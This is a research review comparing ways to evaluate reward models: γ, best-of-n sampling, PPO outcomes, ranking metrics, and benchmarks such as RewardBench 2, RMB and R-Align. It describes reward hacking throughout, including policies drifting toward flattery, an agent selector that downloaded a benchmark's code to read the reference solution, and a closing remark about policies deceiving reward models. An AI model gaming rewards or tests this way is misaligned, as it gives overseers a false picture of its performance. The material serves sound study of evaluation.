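Kim and colleagues report that measuring γ takes more than 500,000 inferences per reward model. This matches scoring 1,024 responses to each of 500 problems, or 512,000 responses in total, about 86 times as many as in RewardBench. Researchers need to generate the responses only once per policy, but every new reward model has to score all of them. Because this takes so much compute, Kim and colleagues recommend looking for tests that track γ with less.

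Their own results suggest a simple one, each reward model's accuracy in best-of-64 sampling, which they measured on the same 500 problems and which requires only 32,000 scores. In a calculation from the published figures, this accuracy explains 99% of the variation in γ (with the exact check) for the MetaMATH policy and 95% for the Llama policy. For these 14 reward models, γ therefore added little information beyond accuracy at a single, moderate n. It could add more for reward models that do well at n = 64 and collapse at larger n, but the gain at n = 1,024 would show that too.

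## Can best-of-n sampling predict what reinforcement learning will do?

The values of γ so far all come from best-of-n sampling, but developers mostly use reward models for reinforcement learning, which changes the policy. A best-of-n test helps them only if its results carry over to reinforcement learning. In the experiments so far, best-of-n tests have reliably exposed bad reward models but have been poor at ranking decent ones.

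### The case for the cheap test

Best-of-n needs no training, so a badly chosen learning rate can't spoil the result. Researchers draw one pool of responses and score it with every reward model. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 responses per prompt, but ran PPO with only 17 reward models. Researchers can also use n to calculate the KL distance instead of estimating it.

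There is a theoretical argument too. With a KL penalty, the best possible policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant. Suppose training replaces each score with the response's percentile u, the share of the starting policy's responses that it outscores. The factor becomes exp(λu), where λ = 1/β. Best-of-n multiplies the probability by n uⁿ⁻¹ instead, and for u close to 1

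uⁿ⁻¹ ≈ exp(−(n − 1)(1 − u))

which is exp((n − 1)u) times a constant. With λ = n − 1, the two methods therefore favour high-ranking responses in nearly the same proportions. Khalaf and colleagues get even closer with a variant called Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of responses. For the same average percentile, its KL distance exceeds the smallest possible one by at most 0.007 nats.

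Best-of-n sampling approximates what reinforcement learning would produce if training used percentiles instead of scores, reached the best possible policy, and treated each prompt separately. Real training usually meets none of these conditions. It responds to the size of the scores, it may stop long before reaching the best policy, and habits learned on one prompt carry over to others.

### How far each method can go

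The number of draws grows exponentially with the KL distance, by a factor of about 2.7 for each additional nat. The last column shows how many standard deviations the highest of n proxy scores lies above the average if the scores are normally distributed.

| n | KL distance (nats) | Average gain in proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,024 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.3 |
| 2 million | 13.5 | 5.0 |

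In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs without a KL penalty, the KL distance from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Doubling the steps therefore roughly quadruples the distance, while doubling n in best-of-n sampling adds at most 0.69 nats.

However, these distances are not comparable between the two methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL distance than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. KL distance also includes policy changes that affect neither score, such as preferring one synonym to another. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores and reached a higher peak gold score. The proxy score is therefore a better, though imperfect, way to match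 optimization pressure between the methods.

A more serious limit is that best-of-n can only select responses that the starting policy already writes. Suppose a policy writes ten-sentence answers, each sentence has a 10% chance of flattering the user, and the reward model counts the flattering sentences. Best-of-n with n = 1,024 usually selects an answer with about five of them. Only one answer in ten billion has ten, so best-of-n will practically never find one.

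Reinforcement learning can reach answers made entirely of flattery in stages. Training first makes flattery more common. Once 40% of sentences flatter the user, one answer in 80 contains eight or more such sentences, and training then reinforces those answers. Eventually all ten sentences are flattery, and the policy is 23 nats from where it started. People might tolerate five compliments but find ten absurd, and the best-of-n curve would then not show the problem.

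Best-of-n can also find reward model faults that reinforcement learning misses. For example, at large n it selects rare responses that the reward model overrates. A training run that samples only a few responses per prompt will seldom encounter these, and if their flaws have nothing in common, the policy can't learn a general habit from them.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives evidence that training adds to the starting model's failures. The researchers trained models to answer questions about images and compared them with the fine-tuned models from which training began. In one run on questions about charts, where the reward checked only the answer's format, the reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times. In many settings, responses whose reward had gone up were more likely than others to be high-scoring but wrong. However,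 a format check is unusually easy to exploit. Showing that best-of-n would miss such failures would also require drawing many responses from the starting model.

### γ and the results of PPO

To compare γ with PPO results, Kim and colleagues used PPO to train MetaMATH-Mistral-7B against ten of their 14 reward models, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct against nine, on 30,000 mathematics problems. Training against the rest would have taken too much computing, and process reward models were hard to use with the Llama policy because its solutions don't divide cleanly into steps. The table gives the MetaMATH results on the 500 test problems, with γ based on the exact answer check.

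| Reward model | γ | Accuracy with best-of-64 | Accuracy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.416 | 56.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.457 | 52.8% | 30.2% |
| internlm2-7b-reward | 0.598 | 46.0% | 29.4% |
| GRM-llama3-8B | 0.736 | 39.6% | 28.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.752 | 39.4% | 28.8% |
| ArmoRM | 0.782 | 37.8% | 27.2% |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 0.801 | 35.6% | 29.2% |
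| Llemma-7b PRM | 0.888 | 32.2% | 27.4% |
| Beaver-7b-v2.0 | 0.970 | 29.6% | 26.8% |
| Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b | 0.994 | 26.2% | 26.0% |

Kim and colleagues report that γ explains more than 70% of the variation in PPO results (r² > 0.7). Calculated from the published figures, r² is 0.75 for the MetaMATH policy and about 0.8 for the Llama policy. Best-of-64 accuracy predicts PPO results nearly as well, with an r² of 0.72 for both policies.

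This is good evidence that best-of-n results carry over to PPO, but the PPO runs optimized the policy only mildly. PPO accuracies span only 4 percentage points, compared with 30 for best-of-64, and each has a standard error of about 2 points. The best PPO run reached 30.2%, while best-of-64 reached 56.2% with the same policy. The experiment therefore shows that γ predicts a small early gain, but doesn't test whether γ predicts which policies would deteriorate under long training.

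The result also depends on the two worst reward models, Beaver and Oasst, whose selections were little better than chance. Without them, r² falls to about 0.6 for each policy.

Kim and colleagues warn against treating γ as the final goal. They tested 16 designs for a benchmark that needs little compute and compared each with both γ and PPO results. One design had a correlation near 0.9 with γ and an r² of 0.74 with PPO results, while another that tracked γ less closely had an r² above 0.83. The difference could be chance because there were so few PPO runs, but best-of-n is still only a proxy for training.

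### Seventeen PPO runs

Malik and colleagues' experiments with RewardBench 2 suggest the opposite. They first drew 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly available language model, to each prompt in seven benchmarks of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and instruction following. Across the 113 reward models, the RewardBench 2 score had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average best-of-16 result.

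The best-of-16 experiment used a fairly weak policy on purpose. Stronger policies got so many of the 16 responses right that it mattered little which one was picked, and results on different benchmarks stopped correlating. A best-of-n test needs a policy whose responses vary in quality, and this may not be the policy a developer wants to train.

Other benchmarks have predicted best-of-n results less well. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites Spearman correlations between −0.4 and 0.4 for the first RewardBench. It also reports that the ranking of process reward models under best-of-n and similar methods changes with the policy.

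Malik and colleagues then used 17 of their own reward models to train the same Tulu policy with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 over nine benchmarks before training. The best-of-16 averages come from a different set of benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on the Tulu preference data, alone or in a mix | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
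| Built on Tulu, trained on deliberately flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on another dataset (Skywork) | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The nine reward models in the first row produced almost equally good policies, although their RewardBench 2 scores span 19 points. Best-of-16 could not rank them either. Within this group, the correlation between best-of-16 scores and the PPO average, calculated from the published figures, is −0.11.

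More surprisingly, the three reward models in the last row had the best results of all 17 in best-of-16 sampling, yet PPO against them barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. By this they mean more than a shared base model, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are both fine-tuned from the same one. A mismatch in training prompts, as in the third row, had a smaller effect.

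Across all 17 runs, the best-of-16 and PPO averages have a correlation of 0.85. Without the three reward models trained on flipped preferences, the correlation is −0.54. Whether the experiment seems to support or discredit best-of-n as a predictor of PPO results therefore depends on which reward models are included.

Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from several PPO settings for each reward model. This is a sensible measure of what a careful developer could achieve, but it leaves out any decline later in training. Reward models that differ in how well they withstand optimization could therefore look alike.

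### Why the lineage effect might appear only in training

Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to favor text from the language model they were built on. They compared how different reward models ranked eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Tulu ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models built on Llama or Qwen did, and the same pattern held for the Llama and Qwen families.

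In best-of-16 sampling, every candidate came from the Tulu policy, so a reward model's preference for Llama-like text could have little effect on which candidate was chosen. PPO can move the policy towards such text, raising the proxy score without improving the answers. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it.

Another possibility is that PPO hardly moved the policy. Reward models built on different language models can have different score scales, and if the scores lie close together, the KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. This would fit the averages of 54.5 to 56.4, which are close to the starting 54.1. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a weaker penalty (0.0325 instead of 0.05) and found the same gap. That counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the penalty changed only slightly.

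Kim and colleagues' results show no such effect. Their Mistral-based policy reached its highest PPO accuracy with a reward model built on Qwen. Their Llama policy did best with internlm2-20b, which beat three reward models built on Llama. This may be because their task was mathematics, where a reward model mostly has to recognise correct solutions and a preference for one model's style matters less than in open-ended conversation.

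The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Kim and colleagues included reward models that were nearly useless on the task, trained the policy only lightly, and measured one narrow skill. All three choices help a best-of-n score predict the result of PPO. Malik and colleagues' decent reward models all brought the policy to about the same level, which left little variation to predict. Their mismatched reward models failed in a way that best-of-n sampling could not reveal, because it only selects among the policy's own responses.

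### Selection in agents and robots

Language models increasingly work as agents, which take many actions in a row, such as running commands on a computer. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) applied best-of-n to each action. At every turn, one language model proposes four or eight actions, and a stronger model picks the one it judges most likely to make progress. The agent carries out only that action. The researchers tested this method on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work in a computer terminal, with four attempts per task.

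| Model proposing the actions | Pass rate without selection | Four candidates | Eight candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% |

A selector that picks actions for apparent progress might choose shortcuts that satisfy the tests without solving the task, which is a form of reward hacking. Bhandari and colleagues had another language model inspect all 2,300 passing attempts for such shortcuts, and it flagged 17. The rate was 0.9% without selection (4 of 430) and 0.7% with it (13 of 1,870), and it did not rise with the number of candidates. In one flagged attempt, the selector repeatedly chose actions that downloaded the benchmark's code and read the reference solution.

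Choosing among only four or eight candidates per turn can still apply a lot of optimization pressure, because the KL distances of successive turns add up. Choosing one of four actions moves the policy by at most 0.64 nats. Attempts with four candidates lasted about 41 turns on average, so the total can reach 26 nats, and with eight candidates it can exceed 40. Best-of-n over complete attempts would need more than 500 billion attempts per task to reach 26 nats.

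These results do not show that reinforcement learning on such tasks is equally safe. Each selector was a capable general-purpose model following an instruction, whereas a trained reward model may have faults that a policy can learn to exploit. The selectors also received no feedback on which of their choices passed. Training a policy on test results would reinforce its successful shortcuts, and Bhandari and colleagues did not train one for comparison. The model used to detect reward hacking was a version of one of the two selectors, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so it may have missed shortcuts that this selector also treated as legitimate.

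Selection alone can cause reward hacking, as *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports for models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The researchers used safety and task scores to choose among up to 75 candidate actions. Choosing at random, with higher odds for higher scores, helped modestly compared with always taking the highest-scoring action. In one setting, it reduced safety violations from 9.8% to 8.2% and raised safe completions from 44.5% to 45.8%.

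### When to trust a pass or a failure

A clear failure at small n is the most trustworthy best-of-n result. If the gold score drops by the time n reaches a few dozen, the responses that the reward model overrates are common enough to appear in ordinary reinforcement learning batches. The worst of Malik and colleagues' reward models had a best-of-16 average of 20.8, and PPO against it lowered the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0.

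A small gain from best-of-n sampling does not have the same implications for reinforcement learning as a fall. One of the nine reward models in the first group had a best-of-16 average of 48.0, about four points below the group mean, but the policy trained on it scored 60.2, as good as the rest. Rejecting a reward model because it selects slightly less well than the others would often be a mistake.

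When the gold score falls only at large n, the selected responses can help predict the effect of training. If they share a fault across many prompts, such as flattery or padding, reinforcement learning can probably train the model to produce it regularly. Unrelated faults on different prompts are a greater danger to a developer who plans to use best-of-n with that many draws than to one who plans to use reinforcement learning.

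Passing a best-of-n test is evidence only about the policy and range of n tested. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that extrapolating to larger n is risky because the result there depends on whether correct or incorrect responses are more common among the very highest scores. Suppose half of all responses are correct, and their scores are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Incorrect responses' scores are also normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. About one response in eight scores above 2, and 63% of those are correct. Only about one in 390 scores above 4, and 26% of those are correct. A test with eight draws would therefore look encouraging, even though the top-scoring response among a thousand draws would usually be incorrect.

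The same work derives a warning sign for drawing too many responses, and computing it requires only the proxy scores. The sign is designed for cases where the scores of correct and incorrect responses form two separate groups, and its reliability elsewhere is unknown.

Passing the best-of-n test gives developers some reason to trust a reward model in reinforcement learning if the model matches the policy's lineage and the training prompts, and if training stays within the range of proxy scores that best-of-n reached. Developers can check the range by comparing the policy's average proxy score during training with the average at the largest n they tested. In the flattery example, the test covers policies that average up to about five flattering sentences per answer. Once the average exceeds five, developers would need to draw a new pool from the current policy and repeat the test.

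Even this check assumes that the policy isn't deliberately deceiving the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that the patterns they measured may not hold for more capable ones.

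## Do more candidates, rankings or margins predict better than single pairs?

A stress test with a thousand draws per prompt takes far more compute than a fixed test like RewardBench. It takes less compute to keep the fixed test and get more information from each prompt by adding candidates, checking the whole ranking or measuring the size of the score gaps. These changes usually make a test somewhat better at predicting the results of optimization, but the choice of responses matters more.

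### The same five answers scored ten ways

Suppose a question has five answers, and judges give them gold scores from 5 down to 1. Answers A and B are correct and the others are wrong. Two hypothetical reward models, P and Q, score the answers as follows.

| Answer | Correct? | Gold score | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| B | Yes | 4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| C | No | 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
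| D | No | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| E | No | 1 | 1.5 | −1.0 |

Model P ranks the best answer first but the worst second. Model Q ranks the answers almost perfectly, but scores a wrong answer, C, slightly higher than both correct ones.

| Measure | Formula | P | Q | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One against many | 1 if A scores above C, D and E, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Strict set accuracy | 1 if every correct answer scores above every wrong one, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
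| Average over correct-wrong pairs | correctly ordered correct-wrong pairs / 6 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy over all pairs | correctly ordered pairs / 10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Kendall correlation | (correctly ordered − misordered pairs) / 10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (N³ − N) | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0 |
| NDCG | sum of relevance / log₂(1 + position), divided by the same sum for the perfect order | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
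| Reciprocal rank | 1 / gold rank of the highest-scoring answer | 1 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Gap-weighted accuracy | gold gaps of correctly ordered pairs / gold gaps of all pairs | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Pearson correlation | covariance of proxy and gold scores / product of their standard deviations | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0 |

N is the number of answers, and d is the difference between an answer's rank by proxy score and its rank by gold score. NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) comes from research on search engines, where a good result counts for more near the top of the page. An answer's relevance here is the number of answers with a lower gold score, from 4 for A to 0 for E.

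The area under the ROC curve is another common measure. The curve plots the share of correct answers scoring above a threshold against the share of wrong answers scoring above it, as the threshold is lowered. For a single prompt, the area equals the average pairwise accuracy over all correct-wrong pairs, so it is 0.83 for P and 0.67 for Q. Pooling the answers to many prompts into one curve is misleading, because most reward models' scores are comparable only within a prompt. For example, a reward model that gives the correct and wrong answers 3 and 2 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another, orders both pairs correctly, but its pooled area is only 0.75.

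P scores higher on four of the ten measures and Q on five. Which model is better depends on how hard a developer optimizes. If the developer draws two of the five answers at random and keeps the one with the higher proxy score, the average gold score is 3.4 with P and 3.7 with Q. If the developer scores all five and keeps the best, the gold score is 5 with P and 3 with Q. Gap-weighted accuracy exactly describes best-of-2 sampling, whose NDR equals 2 × gap-weighted accuracy − 1. Measures that depend on the top answer, such as reciprocal rank, describe heavier selection.

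Comparing scores across tests requires the chance levels in the last column of the table. Guessing gets 50% of single pairs right but 25% of items with one correct answer among four. For strict set accuracy with *a* correct and *b* wrong answers, the chance level is *a*! × *b*! / (*a* + *b*)!, which is 5% for three against three. A score of 60% is therefore mediocre on pairs but respectable on a best-of-four test. NDCG has the highest chance level. A random order of five answers scores 0.81 on average, and even the exact reverse of the right order scores 0.61.

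### Five responses per prompt

Wen and colleagues compared many of these measures using their ten reward models with randomly flipped training labels. They prepared five responses to each prompt and computed each measure. The table gives each measure's Spearman correlation with the NDR.

| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one pair per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy on all ten pairs | 0.656 | 0.671 |
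| Kendall correlation | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.650 | 0.675 |
| NDCG | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| ξ correlation | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Every measure based on five responses, except calibration error, predicted better than single pairs, but by less than 0.05. The differences among these measures are too small to justify choosing one over another. Without ties, the Kendall correlation is twice the accuracy on all ten pairs, minus 1, so the two should rank reward models identically. But their published results differ by 0.009 and 0.015, because of ties or sampling.

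The larger benefit of using more pairs was stability. When Wen and colleagues resampled the test responses, the standard deviation of the result for single pairs was 0.039 under best-of-n and 0.047 under PPO. Using all ten pairs cut these to 0.015 and 0.018. A developer with only one test set is therefore less likely to get a misleading result because of which responses were sampled.

The ξ correlation had the highest figures but is a risky choice. To calculate it, sort the responses by gold score and add up the jumps in proxy rank from each response to the next. Then

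ξ = 1 − 3 × (sum of jumps) / (N² − 1)

A perfect ranking of five responses has four jumps of one place each, so its ξ is 0.5, the highest possible value for five responses. A perfectly reversed ranking has the same jumps and also gets 0.5. This flaw does no harm when every reward model is better than chance. But one reward model that Malik and colleagues trained on flipped preferences scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2, far below chance, and such a model could get a high ξ.

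Expected calibration error predicted almost nothing. It groups pairs by the gap between their proxy scores and compares the share in each group that the reward model orders correctly with the share that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from the gap:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of pairs in the group) × |accuracy − predicted accuracy|

If a reward model gives every response a random score very close to zero, its predicted accuracy is about 50%, which matches its actual accuracy. Its calibration error is therefore almost zero, but it is useless for selecting responses.

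The Pearson correlation, which uses the size of the scores, did no better than the Spearman correlation, which uses only their order. However, all ten reward models started from the same language model and were trained with the same penalty on large scores, so their scales probably differed little. Public reward models differ much more in the spread of their scores, which affects how fast a policy learns, so this experiment gives little evidence about how useful margins are in practice.

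### More responses or more prompts?

A test with five responses per prompt contains 2.5 times as many responses as one with two, so some of the improvement could come from having more data. Wen and colleagues therefore held the total number of responses fixed and varied how many belonged to each prompt. Adding responses to each prompt generally raised the correlation more than adding prompts did. This advantage shrank as the test grew, and enlarging the test beyond about 5,500 responses brought little improvement. More responses per prompt also helped when the team repeated the experiment with a different policy, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

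For tests that rely on human labels, the number of comparisons is a better measure of cost. Ranking five responses can take seven comparisons, so the money for 1,000 ranked lists could instead pay for 7,000 separate pairs. To study this trade-off, Wen and colleagues simulated annotators who sort responses by comparing two at a time. The simulated annotators choose the response with the higher gold score 88% of the time when the scores differ by one point and 60% when they differ by 0.2.

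When the number of comparisons was fixed, longer lists still helped to predict best-of-n results, although with few comparisons the benefit faded quickly as the lists grew. Longer lists did not predict PPO results significantly better. A developer who pays for human comparisons and plans to use PPO therefore has little reason to prefer ranked lists to single pairs.

Randomly flipped labels spread errors over all kinds of responses, so almost any measure that averages how often pairs are ordered correctly detects them. The measures might differ more clearly on reward models with rare but serious faults.

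### Sixteen ways to build a test

Kim and colleagues varied the responses as well as the formula. They built 16 tests from the 500 mathematics problems they had used to measure γ, and scored their 14 public reward models on each test. The correct solutions came from people, GPT-4o or a pool of 11 language models. The wrong ones came from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF, another single model or the pool.

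For each of eight designs, the table shows how much of the variation it explains in γ (with the exact answer check) and in accuracy after PPO. The γ figures are published, and the PPO figures were calculated from the published scores. Each cell gives r² for the MetaMATH policy first, then for the Llama policy.

| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Scoring | r² with γ | r² with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
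| Human | GPT-4 without RLHF | Single pair | 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.25 |
| Human, rewritten by GPT-4o | GPT-4 without RLHF | Single pair | 0.18 / 0.12 | 0.28 / 0.67 |
| Human, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 from the pool | Single pair | 0.82 / 0.60 | 0.73 / 0.62 |
| 1 by GPT-4o in 3 styles | 1 by GPT-4o in 3 styles | Average of 9 pairs | 0.41 / 0.32 | 0.40 / 0.49 |
| Human, rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 from the pool | One against many | 0.92 / 0.74 | 0.74 / 0.70 |
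| Human, rewritten by GPT-4o | 9 from the pool | One against many | 0.94 / 0.80 | 0.67 / 0.68 |
| 3 from the pool | 3 from the pool | Strict | 0.94 / 0.84 | 0.74 / 0.78 |
| 3 from the pool | 3 from the pool | Average of 9 pairs | 0.89 / 0.71 | 0.83 / 0.82 |

The first design, which RewardBench uses for mathematics, barely predicts γ. One likely reason is that people write short solutions. For a problem that asks for the smallest k that makes 240k a perfect cube, the human solution takes two lines, while GPT-4's wrong solution takes eight numbered steps. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens (words or pieces of words), and GPT-4o's rewritten versions averaged 407. A reward model can therefore do well on this test by preferring short answers, without recognizing correct ones.

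The Oasst reward model appears to do this. It chose the human solution over GPT-4's wrong one 95.1% of the time, but only 20.2% after GPT-4o had rewritten the human solution. In best-of-n sampling it was no better than chance. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the best reward models in best-of-n sampling, scored 66.4% on the original pairs and 65.2% on the rewritten ones. A developer choosing between the two models by their scores on the original pairs would have picked the one that did worse in best-of-n sampling.

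For the MetaMATH policy, r² with γ rose from 0.18 to 0.82 when the wrong solution in each pair was drawn at random from a varied pool, even though each problem still had only one pair. Repeating the draw gave 0.819. When every wrong solution came from the same language model, r² ranged from 0.50 to 0.75, depending on the model.

Nine comparisons between restyled versions of the same two solutions were less informative than this single varied pair. These comparisons follow the format of *RM-Bench* (2024), which presents each answer in a concise version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting. Kim and colleagues found that such versions differ little in meaning, so the nine comparisons are largely redundant. In *RM-Bench*'s own check, reward models that scored higher on the benchmark brought larger gains from best-of-n sampling on coding and mathematics.

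Adding candidates from the pool gave a further, smaller improvement, from 0.82 with one wrong solution to 0.92 with three and 0.94 with nine. Strict scoring tracked γ especially well, probably because one overrated wrong answer is enough to fail both a strict item and a best-of-n selection.

For PPO, averaging the nine pairs predicted the results better than strict scoring of the same solutions did. Kim and colleagues suggest that PPO depends more on a stable learning signal than on getting the top of the ranking exactly right.

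The difference could be due to chance, though, because there were so few PPO runs. With the Llama policy, even the poor pairs with GPT-4's wrong solutions predicted PPO results slightly better than the varied pairs (0.67 against 0.62). The tests, γ and PPO accuracy also all use the same 500 problems, so every correlation is higher than a developer with different prompts should expect.

Kim and colleagues built three-against-three tests for coding and safety to see whether the design worked outside mathematics. They compared nine reward models' averaged scores with the results of best-of-16 sampling. On coding, their test predicted the results better than RewardBench or *RM-Bench* did. On safety, the Spearman correlation exceeded 0.6 but r² was not significant, while *RM-Bench* scores correlated strongly and negatively with the results. They did not train policies on coding or safety tasks.

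### Best-of-four in RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six subsets. In five of them, a reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones. Malik and colleagues chose this format partly because random guessing succeeds only 25% of the time, which leaves more room to tell reward models apart. The responses come from 20 language models or human writers, and most of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users.

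The benchmark tests language models that act as judges without producing a score in two ways. The judge either sees all four responses and picks the best, or rates each one separately from 1 to 10. Judges often give several responses the same rating, so a two-way tie for first place that includes the good response earns half a point, and a four-way tie earns a quarter. The benchmark reports the higher of the two results, which slightly favours these judges over ordinary reward models.

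The sixth subset, Ties, has 102 prompts with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." Its score combines two tests:

- whether every correct answer scores above every incorrect one;
- whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

Suppose one reward model gives red 3.0, green 2.8, violet 2.5 and black 1.5, while another gives them 5.0, 2.5, 1.0 and 0.5. Both score all three rainbow colors above black. But the second model scores red four points above violet and violet only half a point above black, so it fails the margin test. A policy trained on it would have a stronger incentive to switch from violet to red than from black to violet, and might end up always answering "red".

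Ties can separate reward models that have similar overall scores. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B average 75.8 and 75.5 on RewardBench 2, but score 82.6 and 67.4 on Ties. Ties scores were only weakly related to best-of-16 results, as expected, because best-of-n sampling ignores margins and the tasks did not reward variety. Testing the margin rule would require training policies on reward models that differ mainly in their margins.

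The overall score weights all subsets equally, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one of the 495 prompts in the relevance subset. The subset on following precise instructions has only 160 prompts, so a score of 50% there has a standard error of four percentage points.

RewardBench 2's new format barely changed the ranking of reward models. Across the 17 that Malik and colleagues used for PPO, scores on RewardBench 2 and the original RewardBench correlated at 0.97. Without the three trained on flipped preferences, the correlation was still about 0.90. Neither benchmark's scores predicted how poorly reward models from a different lineage would do in PPO.

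### Lists in RMB

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares single pairs with longer lists. It uses about 3,200 real user prompts, covering 37 kinds of request for help and 12 kinds of harmful request, and responses from 14 language models. GPT-4 scored each response on a five-point scale. Each list has one winner and at least two lower-scoring losers, and the reward model passes a list only if it prefers the winner to every loser.

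Reward models with similar pairwise accuracy can have very different list scores, as these results on harmful requests show.

| Reward model | Single pairs | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.4% | 51.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9% | 60.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 67.1% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.1% | 29.9% |

Part of the reason may be how each model's mistakes are distributed across prompts. With 100 prompts and three losers each, a reward model that gets 60 of the 300 comparisons wrong has 80% pairwise accuracy. It passes 80% of the lists if it fails every comparison on 20 prompts, but only 40% if it makes one mistake on each of 60 prompts. In RMB, however, the pairs and the lists are separate sets, so differences in their content could also contribute.

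Lists are also more vulnerable to errors in the gold labels. When Zhou and colleagues had people judge 200 of the pairs, GPT-4's labels agreed with them on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. If such disagreements were independent, the labels for both comparisons in the shortest helpfulness list would match human judgment only 57% of the time, so a reward model that agreed perfectly with people would fail many lists.

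Zhou and colleagues report that list scores tracked reward models' best-of-n performance on other benchmarks more closely than pair scores did. The result is encouraging for developers who use best-of-n, but Zhou and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

### Checking the reason as well as the verdict

A generative reward model is a language model that writes a judgment before giving its preference or score. It can therefore choose the better response for a bad reason, a mistake that counting correct preferences doesn't catch. *R-Align* gives the example of a user whose presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic and contains a bulleted list, while the other is cold. The reward model picks the sympathetic response only because the list is easy to read. A policy trained on such judgments could learn to write lists.

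To measure this, the researchers compare each written judgment with a reference explanation. The fidelity score is the share of pairs on which the reward model both picks the right response and identifies the main reason in the reference:

fidelity score = accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts with an unsound reason)

On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, the open models RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B were right on 74.7% and 74.1% of pairs. But 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had an unsound reason, against 40.0% for Qwen3-14B, which gives fidelity scores of 30.6% and 44.5%. When each model was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO, the reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

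Across all the reward models tested, fidelity had a far higher Pearson correlation than accuracy with the trained policy's average score on eight benchmarks. But there were only seven reward models, and leaving out RRM-32B narrows the gap considerably. The last two columns were calculated from the published scores.

| Test set | Accuracy, all seven | Fidelity, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
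|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still does better on every test set. The other six reward models are all built on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, so it is unclear whether the result would hold for a wider range of models.

A comparison of training methods is better evidence than the correlations. The researchers trained one version of each Qwen model to give correct verdicts and another to give sound reasons as well.

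| Reward model | Rewarded for | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Fidelity on HelpSteer3 | Policy average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Correct verdict | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correct verdict and sound reason | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | Correct verdict | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
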